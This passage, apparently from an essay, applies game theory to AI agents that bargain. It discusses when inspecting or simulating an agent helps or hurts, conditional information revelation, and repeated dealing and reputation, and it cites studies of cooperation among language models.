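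Inspection can prevent deals that both sides want. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, two people could start a profitable business together, with one of them choosing the password that protects the profits. If his partner can easily simulate him, she can learn the password and take the money. He expects this and turns the business down. A simulation that reveals only the odds of each choice is safer, because she would learn that he picks the password at random but not which one he picks.

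In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) propose that agents reveal private information only to programs that have committed not to exploit it. Their example is a dispute between two countries over territory. Country 1 proposes a division, and if country 2 refuses it, they fight. Suppose the territory is worth 1 and fighting lowers each country's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 wins with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and country 1 considers a strong and a weak army equally likely.

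Country 1 does best by offering 0.2, which only a weak opponent accepts. This earns it 0.5 on average, compared with 0.4 from offering the 0.6 a strong opponent would need. A strong country 2 therefore goes to war and gets 0.6 on average. It could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences. Country 1 would then offer 0.6 and attack the weak point. If the attack lowered country 2's payoff by 0.1, country 2 would be left with 0.5, less than it gets from war, so it keeps the inspectors out and fights.

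With conditional revelation, country 2's program admits the inspectors only if country 1's program is committed not to attack the weak point and to offer 0.65 if country 2's army is strong and 0.25 if it is weak. The countries don't fight. Country 2 gains 0.05 whether it is strong or weak, and country 1 gains 0.05 on average.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can support any feasible outcome in which each player expects at least as much as it could get if the others set out to punish it. But each program must be able to respond to the other's program, and the players must be unable to fake the information they reveal. The arrangement protects secrets about the army, but the commitments themselves must be visible. Conditions are also unnecessary if country 2 can prove its strength without exposing its weak point. That may be difficult for AI agents, because a neural network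 doesn't necessarily keep the information the other side needs separate from the information that side could exploit.

The ability to prove something can be a disadvantage. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses cases where people can show hard evidence, but whoever sees it would use it to leave them with as little as possible. In some equilibria they do worse than if they had no evidence to show. A buyer whose AI agent can produce a verified record of his budget might face this problem, because a seller could treat a refusal to show it as a sign that he can afford more.

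The other side may not want to look. In another game from Kovařík and colleagues, the player who can simulate gets 2 and the other player gets 1 if simulation is impossible. If she is sure to simulate, the other player commits to a different action, and she gets 1 while the other player gets 2. Being able to look makes her worse off, even when simulating does not itself reduce her payoff, just as firm 2 earned less when it could see firm 1's output. Alice wanted to inspect the AI because its honesty benefited her, but a house seller gains nothing from learning that a buyer has committed himself. To benefit from the instruction, the buyer needs a way to make the seller see it, such as a marketplace that shows it to everyone before bargaining starts.

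### Dealing again instead of inspecting

Perhaps agents that deal with each other often don't need to inspect anything. Suppose two firms' agents play a prisoners' dilemma repeatedly, and each sees afterwards what the other did. Cooperating gives the other side G, defecting gives oneself T, and δ is the probability that they will deal again. If either agent defects, both defect from then on. An agent that always cooperates earns at least as much as one that defects at once if

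G/(1 − δ) ≥ G + T + δT/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ × G ≥ T.

The probability of another deal takes the place of informativeness, so nobody has to read any code. A 70% chance of meeting again supports cooperation against as much temptation as the test does with an informativeness of 0.7.

Reputation works better for a purchasing agent that orders from the same supplier every week than for one that buys a single house. It also requires a cheated party to recognise the cheater next time, which is difficult when a user can open a new account or a developer can replace the model behind an agent without changing its name. Since models of different generations cooperate to different degrees, the record of last year's model may be a poor guide to how this year's will behave.

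Repetition doesn't seem to help language models cooperate much. Kundu and colleagues compared their results with earlier tests of other ways to get language models to cooperate, in which enforceable contracts worked best, followed by mediation, reputation and repetition. When the models judged similarity themselves, similarity scores ranked anywhere from level with contracts to just above repetition. Scores based on how often the models gave the same answers to a hard exam produced almost no cooperation. The comparison is rough because the tests used different models, but it fits an experiment by Kirshner and colleagues (2025), described in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, in which language models acting as principals preferred enforceable incentive contracts to arrangements based on trust.

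Repeated dealing also exposes cheats better than it proves what an agent will refuse. A supplier soon learns whether an agent pays its bills, but can infer little from the agent's past refusals about what its next user will accept, because each user sets different instructions. The platform that runs the agents can more easily build a reputation because it takes part in every negotiation. Sellers could learn over time whether it ever lets a user change a locked instruction. The platform would then play the role that Schelling imagined for firms that never renegotiate.
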